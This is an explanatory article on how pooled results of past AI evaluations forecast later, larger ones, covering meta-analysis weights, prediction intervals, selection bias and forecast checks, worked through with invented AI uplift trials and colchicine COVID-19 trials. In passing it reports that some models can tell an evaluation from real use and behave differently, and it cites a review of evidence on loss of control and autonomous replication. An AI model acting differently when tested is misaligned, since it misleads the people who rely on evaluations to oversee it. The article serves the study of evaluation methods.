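# How well pooled results of past AI evaluations predict later, larger ones

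## What is pooled, and what it is asked to predict

An evaluation of an AI system tests what the system can do, how it tends to behave, or what people achieve with its help. A single evaluation rarely settles a decision, so decision-makers usually combine several. They average scores over many tests, fit a trend line through a series of earlier models, or carry out a meta-analysis, which is a weighted average of the effects found in separate studies of one question. The combined estimate is a *pooled result*. Its users treat it, often without saying so, as a forecast of a later evaluation, the *target evaluation*, which may be a bigger trial, a test of the next model, or a trial in a real workplace. Medical researchers have compared such forecasts with the results of large trials, but in AI the comparisons are few and scattered.

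### Kinds of evaluation

The most familiar kind of AI evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Safety tests check for a dangerous capability or a harmful tendency. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* mentions tests of whether a model can give useful instructions for building weapons and whether it shows gender bias when it rates job applications.

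Other evaluations measure how AI access changes people's performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers studies that randomly assign participants to work with or without AI. A biology study, for example, might randomly choose which novices can use a language model during laboratory work, then compare how many in each group complete the procedure. Researchers often call the gain *uplift*, but definitions vary. According to the same guidelines, the research organisation RAND uses the word for any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for changes between one model version and the next. An average over studies that define uplift so differently would be hard to interpret.

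Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that anyone who declares a system fit for use is predicting that it will perform acceptably on future tasks, much as a university that admits students on exam results is predicting how they will do in their courses. In psychology, a test's predictive validity is how well it forecasts later scores. Burden also separates performance, the score on one test, from capability, the underlying ability that produces scores on many tests. Two systems that each score 80%, one on easy questions and the other on hard ones, have the same performance but very different capabilities. An average over benchmarks therefore depends on the mix of difficulty its makers chose.

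### How pooling works

The standard method for pooling results comes from medicine. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, a medical review organisation, describes two stages. The analyst first expresses each study's result as an effect on a common scale, then takes a weighted average of the effects. The usual weight is one divided by the square of the study's standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth due to chance alone. Large studies generally have small standard errors, so they count for more.

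Suppose three trials each measure how many percentage points the same AI assistant adds to people's success rate on a task.

| Trial | Gain (points) | Standard error | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24 | 10 | 0.01 | 5% |
| Medium | 14 | 5 | 0.04 | 19% |
| Large | 4 | 2.5 | 0.16 | 76% |

The pooled gain is (24 × 0.01 + 14 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.16) / (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16) = 1.44 / 0.21, or about 6.9 points, with a standard error of 2.2. A simple average would have been 14, because it weights the small trial as heavily as the large one.

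This calculation is a *fixed-effect* analysis, usually read as assuming that all three trials estimate the same true gain and differ only by chance. A *random-effects* analysis allows the true gain to differ from trial to trial, perhaps because the participants or the tasks differed, and estimates the centre of that spread. The size of the spread is the between-study variance, τ². The analyst adds τ² to each trial's squared standard error before computing the weights, which makes the weights more equal. In the example, a τ² of 50 (true gains that typically differ from their centre by about 7 points) raises the pooled gain from 6.9 to 11.1, because the small trial now has 18% of the weight. The choice between these two forecasts depends on how much the analyst believes the trials have in common. Deeks and colleagues also warn that the confidence interval of a random-effects average describes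 only the uncertainty about the centre. A forecast for one new study needs a wider range, the prediction interval.

Pooling in AI is usually looser than this. Benchmark averages commonly weight every test equally, whatever its size. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, reports the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half of the time, and forecasters extend the trend across successive models. Sometimes researchers pool studies by judgement instead of calculation, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) did with 19 safety studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Three of them independently rated each study's validity against a fixed list of questions, settled differences by majority vote, and turned the ratings into labels. Their overall label for loss of control, "weakly plausible", describes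 the strength and direction of the evidence and is explicitly not a probability. Such a label can guide research, but a later evaluation could hardly measure how wrong it was.

### Four ways to be later and larger

A target evaluation can exceed the pool by having more questions or runs, more participants, newer models, or a more realistic setting. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) describes a benchmark score as the product of a model, a benchmark and its version, a prompting method, a computing budget, a scoring procedure and a date, plus random error. More questions and participants mainly reduce the random error, whereas a newer model or a new setting changes the other terms and therefore the quantity being measured.

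Adding questions makes a score more precise. If a model would answer 70% of all questions of some type correctly, the standard error of its score is about 4.6 points on a random sample of 100 questions and about 1.4 points on a sample of 1,000. Repeated runs on the same questions average out the model's own inconsistency, but they don't reduce the error that comes from which questions were sampled. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats estimating *benchmark accuracy*, on a fixed set of questions, as a separate problem from estimating *generalised accuracy*, over the wider population of similar questions. A pooled score that has hardly any error as an estimate of benchmark accuracy may still be a rough estimate of generalised accuracy.

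Adding participants has the same effect. With success rates near one half, the standard error of the difference between groups is about 16 percentage points with 20 people in each group, and 5 with 200. Larger trials sometimes differ in other ways too. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues point out in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* that early, small medical trials may enrol mostly high-risk patients, who have more to gain, and that staff in large trials may apply a treatment less thoroughly. An AI trial that grows from a few dozen volunteers to several hundred employees could easily change in similar ways.

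A newer model is a different object of study. The guidelines for randomised trials say that a single study gives evidence about one specific configuration of model, task and users, not about the effects of AI in general. New models also tend to come with new versions of the tests. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its task suite, and found that a doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). Seven systems is a small sample, but the estimate is enough to show that combining scores from two versions into a single trend can mislead.

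The largest change comes from a more realistic setting. Chan observes that users expose a released model to a far wider range of requests than any laboratory can try. NIST's ARIA programme therefore supplements model testing with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and field tests with human users, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. None of the 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed had high external validity, meaning good grounds for expecting the finding to hold outside the experiment. In a comment to NIST that draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, Princeton University researchers cite a growing number of field reports of a gap between AI agents' benchmark scores and their results in deployment, though they call their own findings preliminary. AI evaluations also have a complication that drug trials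 lack, because some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. If so, even a very large test may mainly measure how a model behaves when it is being tested.

These differences determine what a failed forecast means. The three invented trials gave a fixed-effect estimate of 6.9 points. Suppose a much larger trial, with the same model and the same kind of participants, finds a gain of 1 point with a standard error of 1. Chance would produce a gap that wide less than one time in fifty, so we would suspect a problem with the earlier trials or with how they came to be included in the pool. If the same gap appeared in a larger trial that used a newer model or took place in working offices, the pooled result may still have been correct for the old model in the laboratory.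 The mistake would then be applying it to different conditions, which more trials of the old kind would not have prevented.

### How selection distorts a pool

Publication bias arises when a study's results affect whether anyone can find it. If ten teams test an AI tutor and only the four whose pupils improve publish their results, a meta-analysis of those four will overstate the benefit. A related distortion can affect AI safety research. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence on the debate, and they acknowledge that this probably over-represents striking positive findings, since null results attract less attention.

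A small-study effect is the tendency of smaller studies to report larger effects than bigger studies of the same question. Small trials suggested that intravenous magnesium after a heart attack reduced deaths, but a very large trial found no benefit. Publication bias is one possible cause. Sterne and colleagues list others, including weaker methods in small studies and real differences between the patients or treatments, and doubt that publication bias fully explains the magnesium case. Random-effects pooling makes the problem worse because it shifts weight towards the small studies, as it did in the example above.

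The winner's curse is the tendency of results chosen for being large to shrink when the test is repeated. If ten models each have a true accuracy of 70% and each answers a separate random sample of 100 questions, the best score will be about 77% on average, and the model that got it will fall back towards 70% on new questions.

Choosing results by statistical significance is the same kind of selection. Suppose the true gain from an assistant is 5 points and the standard error of each trial is also 5. Only estimates of at least 9.8 points in either direction are significant at the conventional 5% level. About 17% of trials will produce one, and their estimates will average around two and a half times the true gain. The 17% is the *power* of each trial, its probability of detecting the real effect. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020)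 proves that the relative overestimate grows as power falls. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that a randomised trial of median power that reaches significance will exaggerate the effect by an expected factor of 2.9. Pooling does not correct this, because the average of ten inflated estimates is also inflated, and its small standard error makes it look trustworthy.

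### Who relies on the forecasts, and on what evidence

AI developers set risk thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Many thresholds refer to an increase in what people can do, which only a human study measures directly. A developer with benchmark scores and a small pilot must therefore guess what a proper trial would show. The guidelines for randomised trials add that such thresholds often do not specify whether the comparison group already has AI help.

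Evaluators need forecasts to choose which tests are worth running. Chan proposes making these forecasts explicit by showing a team the results of some evaluations, asking it to predict the results of others that it cannot yet run, and grading its predictions. A team that does little better than chance has reason to test more widely before release. Chan concedes that running the extra tests may sometimes be simpler.

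The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that providers must assess. There is little evidence to base that assessment on. Uuk and colleagues had only two studies of autonomous replication, the ability of a system to copy itself and keep running without help, and the two had opposite results.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of AI meta-analyses with the large evaluations that followed them. The public record would make such a comparison difficult. Costa assembled 71 quantitative findings about advanced AI systems, nearly all of them benchmark results. Of these, 52 came from a single METR programme and only six from peer-reviewed publications. Because findings from one programme share tasks and methods, he estimates that the whole set is as diverse as one drawn equally from fewer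 than two sources. His audit is a single-author preprint based on a selected sample, and a different selection would give different percentages. NIST writes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge.

The direct evidence on AI is therefore a set of separate cases, and a rate of success or failure over many forecasts has to come from other fields. In medicine, large trials have followed meta-analyses of small ones on many questions. The social sciences have large replications of published findings. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 positive claims, or 55%, held up in new studies with ample power to detect the original effects. These records are most useful for understanding sampling error and selection, which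 work the same way in any field that publishes studies. They are less useful for understanding the turnover of AI models, because a drug is the same compound in the pilot and the large trial, whereas the model in an AI pilot may have a successor before the larger study starts enrolling participants.

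## How a pooled result becomes a forecast

To forecast the result of one new study, an analyst needs a prediction interval as well as an average. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed a simple way to calculate the interval, and most meta-analysis software now offers a version of it. They argued that prediction may be the most relevant product of a meta-analysis, because people usually review research to apply it in new settings.

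### From study results to an average

Suppose five studies give novices a laboratory task and randomly allow half of them to use an AI assistant. Each study reports a risk ratio, which is the share of people who finish the task with AI divided by the share who finish without it. Statisticians say "risk" even when the outcome is welcome. A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference. Analysts work with the natural logarithm of the ratio, because a doubling and a halving are then equally far from zero, and then convert the result back to a ratio.

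| Study | Risk ratio | Log risk ratio | Standard error of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| B | 1.28 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| C | 1.49 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| D | 1.73 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| E | 2.34 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

There are k studies, and study i has an observed log ratio yᵢ with standard error sᵢ. In the random-effects model, yᵢ is the study's true effect, θᵢ, plus sampling error with standard deviation sᵢ, and the true effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². The analyst estimates μ and τ² from the values of yᵢ and sᵢ.

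The estimate of τ² begins with a measure of how much the results disagree:

Q = Σ (yᵢ − F)² / sᵢ²

Here F is the fixed-effect average and Σ means the sum over all the studies. If every study had the same true effect, Q would be about k − 1 on average. The DerSimonian–Laird method, the simplest in common use, converts any excess into a variance:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (A − B/A)

A is the sum of the values 1/sᵢ², and B is the sum of their squares. If the formula gives a negative value, the analyst sets τ² to zero. In the example, Q is 20, compared with an expected 4, which gives τ² = 0.09 and τ = 0.30. Because the standard errors are equal, the analyst can also get τ² by subtracting the sampling variance, 0.15² = 0.0225, from the variance of the five log ratios, 0.1125. A related measure, I², is the share of the variation in results that reflects real differences between studies, here 80%.

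The weights, the average and its standard error follow:

wᵢ = 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²)

M = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

SE(M) = 1 / √(Σ wᵢ)

M is the estimate of μ. Every study in the example has the same weight, 8.89, so M is the simple average, 0.40, and SE(M) is 0.15. The usual 95% confidence interval is 0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.15. As ratios, the average is 1.49 and the interval runs from 1.11 to 2.00.

A fixed-effect analysis of the same data would leave out τ² and give a much narrower interval of 1.31 to 1.70. This mistake is common. Riley, Higgins and Deeks (2011), in *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, looked at 31 Cochrane reviews that had not used a random-effects model and found potentially moderate or large differences between studies in 26 of them. When true effects differ, the standard error of the average can't fall below τ/√k, which is 0.13 here, however many people each of the five studies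 enrolled.

### From the average to a new study

A confidence interval for the average does not show how much results vary between studies. Higgins and colleagues illustrated this by comparing eight real trials, whose results varied no more than expected by chance, with an artificial set of 80 highly varied studies that had the same average and standard error. The confidence intervals were identical, but a new study in the second set could have a result far from the average.

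The true effect in a new study can differ from M for two reasons. M may miss the real centre, with variance SE(M)², and the new study may lie away from the centre, with variance τ². If these errors are independent, their variances add up, and the prediction interval is

M ± t × √(τ² + SE(M)²)

The multiplier t replaces the usual 1.96 to allow for error in the estimate of τ. It comes from the t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. Its size depends on the *degrees of freedom*, roughly the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating the spread. Higgins and colleagues used k − 2, so five studies give 3 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 3.18. The interval is then 0.40 ± 3.18 × √(0.09 + 0.0225), or 0.40 ± 1.07, which as a ratio runs from 0.51 to 4.3. On average, AI seems to raise the success rate by half, but in a new setting it might halve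 or quadruple the rate.

An interval this wide is more useful with probabilities attached. In *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) propose reporting the proportion of comparable studies whose true effect would be expected to fall beyond a meaningful threshold. By their method, about 15% of studies like the five above would have a true ratio below 1, meaning AI made people worse at the task, and about 22% would have a true ratio above 2. A developer whose safety threshold was a doubling of novices' success could use the 22% figure directly.

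Nobody observes a true effect, however. A target evaluation reports an estimate with its own standard error, u, so the interval for its observed result needs another term:

M ± t × √(τ² + SE(M)² + u²)

If the target is as precise as the earlier studies, with u = 0.15, the interval widens to between 0.46 and 4.8. Higgins and colleagues consider the interval for the true effect more relevant for most purposes. But checking a forecast against a published result requires the wider interval, because the published result includes sampling error.

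Making the target study larger reduces only u. A small target with u = 0.50 has an interval from 0.22 to 10, while a very large one has the interval for the true effect, 0.51 to 4.3. The very large study would measure the effect in its own setting almost perfectly, but nobody can know beforehand where that effect lies in the distribution. More past studies would narrow the interval somewhat, because analysts could estimate both the centre and τ more precisely, but even an unlimited number would leave it at 0.83 to 2.7. To narrow it further, an analyst has to explain why the effects differ, perhaps by finding that AI helps more with long procedures than with short ones. Deeks and colleagues advise against such an analysis, known as meta-regression, with fewer than ten studies.

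A large target study can therefore find no effect without contradicting a pool whose average is clearly positive. IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016), in *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, checked how often this was possible in 479 medical meta-analyses from Cochrane, all with a statistically significant average and some estimated variation between studies. The prediction interval included a null effect in 347 of them (72%), and in 97 (20%) it included an effect as large as the average in the opposite direction.

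### The dispute over degrees of freedom

The choice of k − 2 has no firm derivation. Earlier statisticians had suggested values from k − 4 to k − 1 for the interval around the average, and Higgins and colleagues adopted k − 2 as a compromise. In *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?*, Jackson and White (2018) call the use of the t-distribution an "ad hoc modification". In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) write that k − 2 has "no convincing theoretical basis".

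The Cochrane handbook now uses k − 1. Siemens and colleagues prefer it because the confidence interval of the average can then use the same multiplier, and the two intervals coincide when the estimate of τ² is zero. Some software uses the normal distribution by default. For the five studies the options give quite different forecasts:

| Rule | Multiplier with 5 studies | Prediction interval | Multiplier with 30 studies |
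|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 1.96 | 0.77 to 2.9 | 1.96 |
| k − 1 | 2.78 | 0.59 to 3.8 | 2.05 |
| k − 2 | 3.18 | 0.51 to 4.3 | 2.05 |

The choice of distribution hardly matters with 30 studies, but it can reverse a conclusion when there are only a handful. Mátrai and colleagues recalculated a meta-analysis of seven trials of the antidepressant vortioxetine, in which the average benefit was clear. The prediction intervals based on the t-distribution included the possibility of no benefit, while the one based on the normal distribution did not. The choice also affects the confidence interval for the average. For pools like the example, the recommended interval in Cochrane's software now uses the k − 1 multiplier, which widens it from 1.11–2.00 to 0.98–2.3. With the wider interval, the five studies don't quite rule out there being no effect on average.

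A Bayesian analysis avoids the choice of degrees of freedom by giving τ a probability distribution and averaging the forecast over all its plausible values. Higgins and colleagues tried both approaches on 14 studies that compared people with eating disorders and healthy people on a task-switching test. The simple formula gave a prediction interval of −0.01 to 0.74 standard deviations. The Bayesian analysis gave a wider one, −0.12 to 0.84, because it allowed more fully for uncertainty about τ. But the analyst must instead choose a starting distribution for τ, and with a different conventional choice the Bayesian interval narrowed to about −0.01 to 0.73.

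### Too few studies to estimate τ

All of these intervals depend on an estimate of τ, and an estimate from only five studies is very imprecise. In the example, the method that Cochrane's software uses gives a 95% confidence interval for τ of 0.13 to 0.95. The prediction interval would be 1.1 to 2.0 if τ were known to be 0.13, and 0.19 to 12 if it were known to be 0.95.

The between-study variance, τ², is also hard to estimate from real data. In their Cochrane webinar *Demonstration of New Random-Effects Methods in RevMan*, Veroniki and McKenzie (2025) analysed six trials of acupuncture for period pain. The DerSimonian–Laird method, which often underestimates τ², gave 1.43. The method that Cochrane now recommends gave 2.82, with a confidence interval from 0.82 to 19.51. The estimated average effect was nearly the same under both methods, at −2.25 and −2.29 respectively.

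A bad estimate of τ typically makes the interval too wide or too narrow but has little effect on its centre. The exception is a pool with a small-study effect, where the estimate can also shift the centre because it affects how much weight the small studies get.

An estimate of zero variation between studies is especially risky, because the prediction interval then has no term for real differences between them. IntHout and colleagues found 441 statistically significant Cochrane meta-analyses with an estimate of zero. When they instead assumed modest variation, an I² of 20%, the prediction interval included the value for no effect in 75% of these meta-analyses.

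Mátrai and colleagues simulated 3,024 combinations of study number, study size, τ² and shape of the distribution of true effects. When there were few studies, most intervals were too wide and an occasional one was far too narrow. With five studies and large real differences, the method with average coverage closest to 95% produced intervals containing more than 99% of the true effects about 60% of the time. Rare intervals that contained only 20% to 60% of them lowered the average. The 95% therefore describes the method's average over many uses, and a single interval from five studies may contain a very different share of the true effects. This also changes how one should read the 72% from IntHout and colleagues. The typical meta-analysis in their database had only four studies, and Mátrai and colleagues argue that so many intervals included the value for no effect largely because intervals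 from so few studies tend to be too wide.

Advice on the minimum number of studies varies accordingly. Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals from about five studies, provided that small and large studies do not report systematically different effects. Veroniki and McKenzie present a model protocol that requires ten. Mátrai and colleagues advise at least 15, or 30 if I² is below 50%, and by their standard nobody should publish a prediction interval for the example. For fewer than five studies, Higgins and colleagues suggest showing the individual results without an average, or borrowing a plausible τ from similar meta-analyses. Anyone borrowing a τ for AI evaluations would first have to decide which field's studies vary about as much as AI studies do, and the width of the forecast would depend on that decision.

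### A pool shifted by selection

Publication bias mainly shifts the centre of the forecast. Suppose that study A, the only one in which people did worse with AI, is never published. The average rises from 1.49 to 1.67, and the estimate of τ falls from 0.30 to 0.21 because the missing result came from one end of the range. The published studies then look more favourable and more consistent than the full set.

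Higgins and colleagues describe bias by splitting each study's effect into the true effect and a bias. The average from a random-effects analysis is then the average true effect plus the average bias. If the true effects and biases are unrelated, τ² is the sum of their variances. A bias that all the studies share moves the centre of the interval without changing its width. Biases that differ from study to study widen the interval, and they also move its centre unless they happen to cancel out, which Deeks and colleagues think is unlikely.

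The formula therefore forecasts the result of another study with the same kinds of bias as the old ones. Large target evaluations often have stricter methods, and their results are likely to become public whatever they are, so those results should tend to fall on one side of the forecast. A single error may go unnoticed inside a wide interval, but a run of errors in the same direction would reveal the bias.

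### Shared models and shared questions

The formulas also assume that the studies err independently. AI evaluations can easily violate this assumption, because several may test the same model or draw on the same set of questions. Higgins and colleagues repeat the statistician D. R. Cox's warning to be extremely cautious about assuming that systematic errors in different parts of the data are independent and average zero.

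If k results are equally precise and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be if the errors were independent. Together, the results carry as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five results carry as much information as about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more results with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/ρ, which is two. The errors of the findings in Costa's audit may well be correlated in this way.

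Comparing the studies with one another doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose all five studies in the example used the same AI model, and the benefit varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.30 on the log scale. If this model is unusually helpful, all five results overestimate the benefit of models in general by the same amount. The estimate of τ stays at 0.30, because it reflects only the differences among the five results. If the target study uses another model chosen from the same range, the forecast should account for how far both the old and new models depart from the average. That adds 0.30² to the variance twice and widens the prediction interval from 0.51–4.3 to roughly 0.27–8.3. If the target study uses the same model, the original interval is correct, because the model's departure from the average affects the pooled result and the target equally.

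Dependence of this kind makes the interval too narrow. It does not push the centre in any particular direction, although any one pool will be off by whatever error its studies share. Shared questions can also push the centre upwards, because if they had leaked into the training data of every model tested, all the scores would be too high.

### A target outside the pooled population

The formula assumes *exchangeability*, which is a judgement about the sizes of the effects. The effects in the old studies and the new one may differ, but before seeing any results the analyst has no reason to expect a larger effect in one than in another. Mathematically, reordering the studies doesn't change the joint probability distribution of their effects. Higgins and colleagues stress that the studies don't have to be a random sample from some population of studies. They never are, since researchers design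 each study in the light of earlier ones.

A newer model usually breaks the assumption, because people expect it to be more helpful than its predecessors. If it raises the log ratio by 0.30 in every setting, the true effects in new studies will centre on a ratio of 2.0, while the forecast remains centred on 1.49. The formula doesn't widen the interval to compensate, because the five old studies hold no information about the change. An analyst who expects a shift but doesn't know its direction can widen the interval by judgement. Adding a variance of 0.30² to the example gives an interval of 0.36 to 6.2, but that 0.30 would be a guess.

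Sometimes a forecast can rest on the weaker assumption that effects are exchangeable after adjusting for a known difference, such as the users' experience or the model's release date. Trend extrapolation across successive models relies on this assumption. The adjustment requires past studies that differ in the relevant respect, so an analyst with only five studies of novices can't estimate how the effect changes with expertise.

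Higgins and colleagues apply a prediction interval to a new study similar enough to the old ones to be eligible for the same meta-analysis. We can therefore check a proposed target by asking whether it would be eligible. Another laboratory study with novices, similar tasks and a model of the same generation probably would be, but a trial of next year's model in working laboratories would not. The formula is no basis for expecting that trial's result to fall inside the interval 95% of the time.

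## How the accuracy of such forecasts is tested

Researchers can judge a forecast against the target result in several ways, and these can give opposite verdicts on the same pair of numbers. One example is colchicine, a gout drug that doctors tried against COVID-19. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) took 25 published meta-analyses of COVID-19 treatments and pooled the small and large trials in each one separately. For deaths among colchicine patients, 16 small trials gave an average ratio of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.99), a reduction of about a fifth. Four large trials, with 22,320 patients in total, gave 1.01 (0.95 to 1.08). In this example, the small-trial average is treated as the forecast and the large-trial average as the target.

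Kim and colleagues label these figures odds ratios, but they appear to be risk ratios. A risk ratio compares the share of patients who die in each group, while an odds ratio compares the number of deaths divided by the number of survivors. In the large corticosteroid trial in the same table, 482 of 2,104 patients on the drug died, compared with 1,110 of 4,321 in the control group. Those counts give a risk ratio of 0.89, which matches the table, and an odds ratio of 0.86. *Colchicine for the treatment of patients with COVID-19* (Cheema, Jafar and colleagues, 2024), the meta-analysis that supplied the colchicine trials, explicitly used risk ratios.

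### Agreement on statistical significance

The simplest check is whether the pool and the target agree on statistical significance. For colchicine they disagree, because the small trials show a significant benefit and the large ones don't. With many pairs, an analyst can count the verdicts in a two-by-two table. Counting a result as positive if it shows a significant benefit, the 25 pairs from Kim and colleagues divide as follows:

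| | Large trials positive | Large trials not positive |
|---|---|---|
| Small trials positive | 2 | 4 |
| Small trials not positive | 4 | 15 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of targets with a significant benefit whose pools also showed one, here 2 of 6, or 33%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of pools with a significant benefit whose targets also showed one, which is also 2 of 6. The *negative predictive value* is the share of pools without a significant benefit whose targets also showed none, here 15 of 19, or 79%.

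The verdicts agree in 17 of 25 pairs (68%), but most of that agreement would occur by chance, since most results of both kinds are not positive. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Six of the 25 results are positive in each group, so chance agreement is (6/25)² + (19/25)², or 0.635. Kappa is 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

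All of these numbers depend on what counts as positive. If any ratio below 1 counts, whether significant or not, sensitivity rises to 14 of 16 (88%), but kappa falls to −0.02. Sensitivity is high under this definition because the small trials pointed to a benefit in 22 of the 25 pairs, and predicting a benefit for every treatment would give a sensitivity of 100%.

Significance also combines the size of an effect with the precision of the study. For corticosteroids, the small trials gave 0.91 (0.80 to 1.04) and the large trial gave 0.89 (0.81 to 0.98). The table counts this pair as a failure, although the estimates are almost the same. Even two flawless studies of the same real effect, each with 80% power, would agree on significance only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

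### The size of the difference

A better question is whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain. Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, describe a general method for comparing two separate estimates, each with its own standard error. If M is the pooled average, Y is the target result and u is the target's standard error, the test statistic is

z = (M − Y) / √(SE(M)² + u²)

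A z value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. For ratios, the analyst can calculate each standard error by dividing the width of the 95% confidence interval, on the log scale, by 3.92. The colchicine intervals give standard errors of 0.124 for the small trials and 0.033 for the large ones. The log ratios differ by −0.258, with a standard error of 0.128, so z is −2.02 and p = 0.043.

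Kim and colleagues report p = 0.034. Rounding in the published figures is enough to explain the gap. Efird (2024), in *Epidemiology of Rounding Error*, compared two risk ratios reported to two digits and got p-values of 0.035, 0.043 or 0.053, depending on which parts of the confidence intervals he used to recover the standard errors. When p-values are this close to 0.05, it matters little whether they fall above or below it.

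Vague forecasts pass the z-test more easily than precise ones. *Immunologic Dysregulation and Hypercoagulability as a Pathophysiologic Background in COVID-19 Infection*, a 2021 review, cites a pool of three randomised colchicine trials with an odds ratio of 0.49 (0.20 to 1.24). That forecast of roughly half as many deaths was much further from the truth than 0.78, but comparing it with the large trials gives p = 0.12, so by this test it does not conflict with them. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that trials rarely have the power to detect such differences, so a non-significant test can create a false sense of consistency.

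The test also assumes the two estimates are independent, which is false if the pool includes the target or shares a control group with it. *The Epidemiologic Comparison of Two Correlated Relative Risks* gives the correction, which is to subtract twice the covariance of the two estimates from the sum of their variances. When the target is a single study, the analyst should normally also add τ² under the square root, as in a prediction interval.

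The *ratio of odds ratios* measures the size of the difference. It is the pool's odds ratio divided by the target's, or a ratio of risk ratios if the data are in that form. For colchicine it is 0.78 / 1.01, or 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.99. If ratios below 1 mean benefit, a result below 1 means the small trials were more favourable. Kim and colleagues reversed the coding of some outcomes so that this reading always applies, then averaged the ratios over all 25 pairs and got 0.85.

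Such an average measures systematic exaggeration, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. A pair with a ratio of 0.5 and a pair with a ratio of 2 average to 1 on the log scale, although both forecasts were wrong by a factor of two. The ratio also doesn't show why a forecast was wrong. Cheema and colleagues found signs of publication bias among the colchicine trials, but also noted that the largest trial, RECOVERY, started treatment late, at a median of nine days after symptoms began.

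The choice of scale matters most when the groups have very different baseline risks. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* uses a British trial in which ultrasound reduced the share of patients having hip treatment from 97% to 68% in one group. In another group, 32% of patients not given ultrasound had treatment. Assuming the same risk ratio gives a forecast of 23% with ultrasound, while assuming the same odds ratio gives 3.5%. The observed figure was 28%. The choice matters much less for colchicine, where simply adding up the deaths in each set of trials gives a ratio of risk ratios of 0.77 and a ratio of odds ratios of 0.74.

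To stop opposite errors from cancelling, an analyst can ignore their direction. The *mean absolute error* over n pairs is

MAE = (1/n) Σ |Mᵢ − Yᵢ|

The colchicine pair contributes 0.26 on the log scale. This measure is easy to understand, but it ignores the forecaster's stated uncertainty and counts noise in the target as forecast error. Even a perfect forecast of the true effect would miss the observed result by 0.8u on average. COLCORONA, a colchicine trial in outpatients, had 4,488 participants, according to *Colchicine for COVID-19 in the community (PRINCIPLE)*. But few of them died, and *The role of colchicine in the management of COVID-19* gives the trial's risk ratio for death as 0.56, with an interval from 0.19 to 1.67. A perfect forecast would miss a result that imprecise by about 0.44 on average, so the small-trial pool's miss of 0.33 is not evidence against the pool. A target evaluation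 needs enough cases of the outcome being forecast, as well as many participants.

### Coverage and the interval score

*Coverage* takes the forecaster's stated uncertainty into account. It is the share of target results that fall inside their forecast intervals. For 95% prediction intervals for observed results, that share should be about 95%.

The estimated variation between the 20 colchicine trials is zero, which may well be too low, so the table below also includes an interval that assumes a τ of 0.10. The target is 1.01.

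| Interval from the small trials | Range | Contains 1.01? | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval of the average | 0.61 to 0.99 | No | 1.28 |
| Prediction interval, τ = 0, normal distribution | 0.61 to 1.00 | No | 0.82 |
| Prediction interval, τ = 0, k − 1 rule | 0.59 to 1.02 | Yes | 0.54 |
| Prediction interval, τ = 0.10, k − 1 rule | 0.55 to 1.10 | Yes | 0.69 |

The forecast that failed the z-test can therefore pass a coverage check. When τ is zero, the z-test and the prediction interval based on the normal distribution are the same calculation, and the forecast narrowly fails both. It passes if the interval allows for uncertainty about τ or for modest real differences between trials. Passing this way is only weak evidence of accuracy, because an interval from 0.55 to 1.10 is compatible with colchicine preventing almost half of deaths or causing 10% more.

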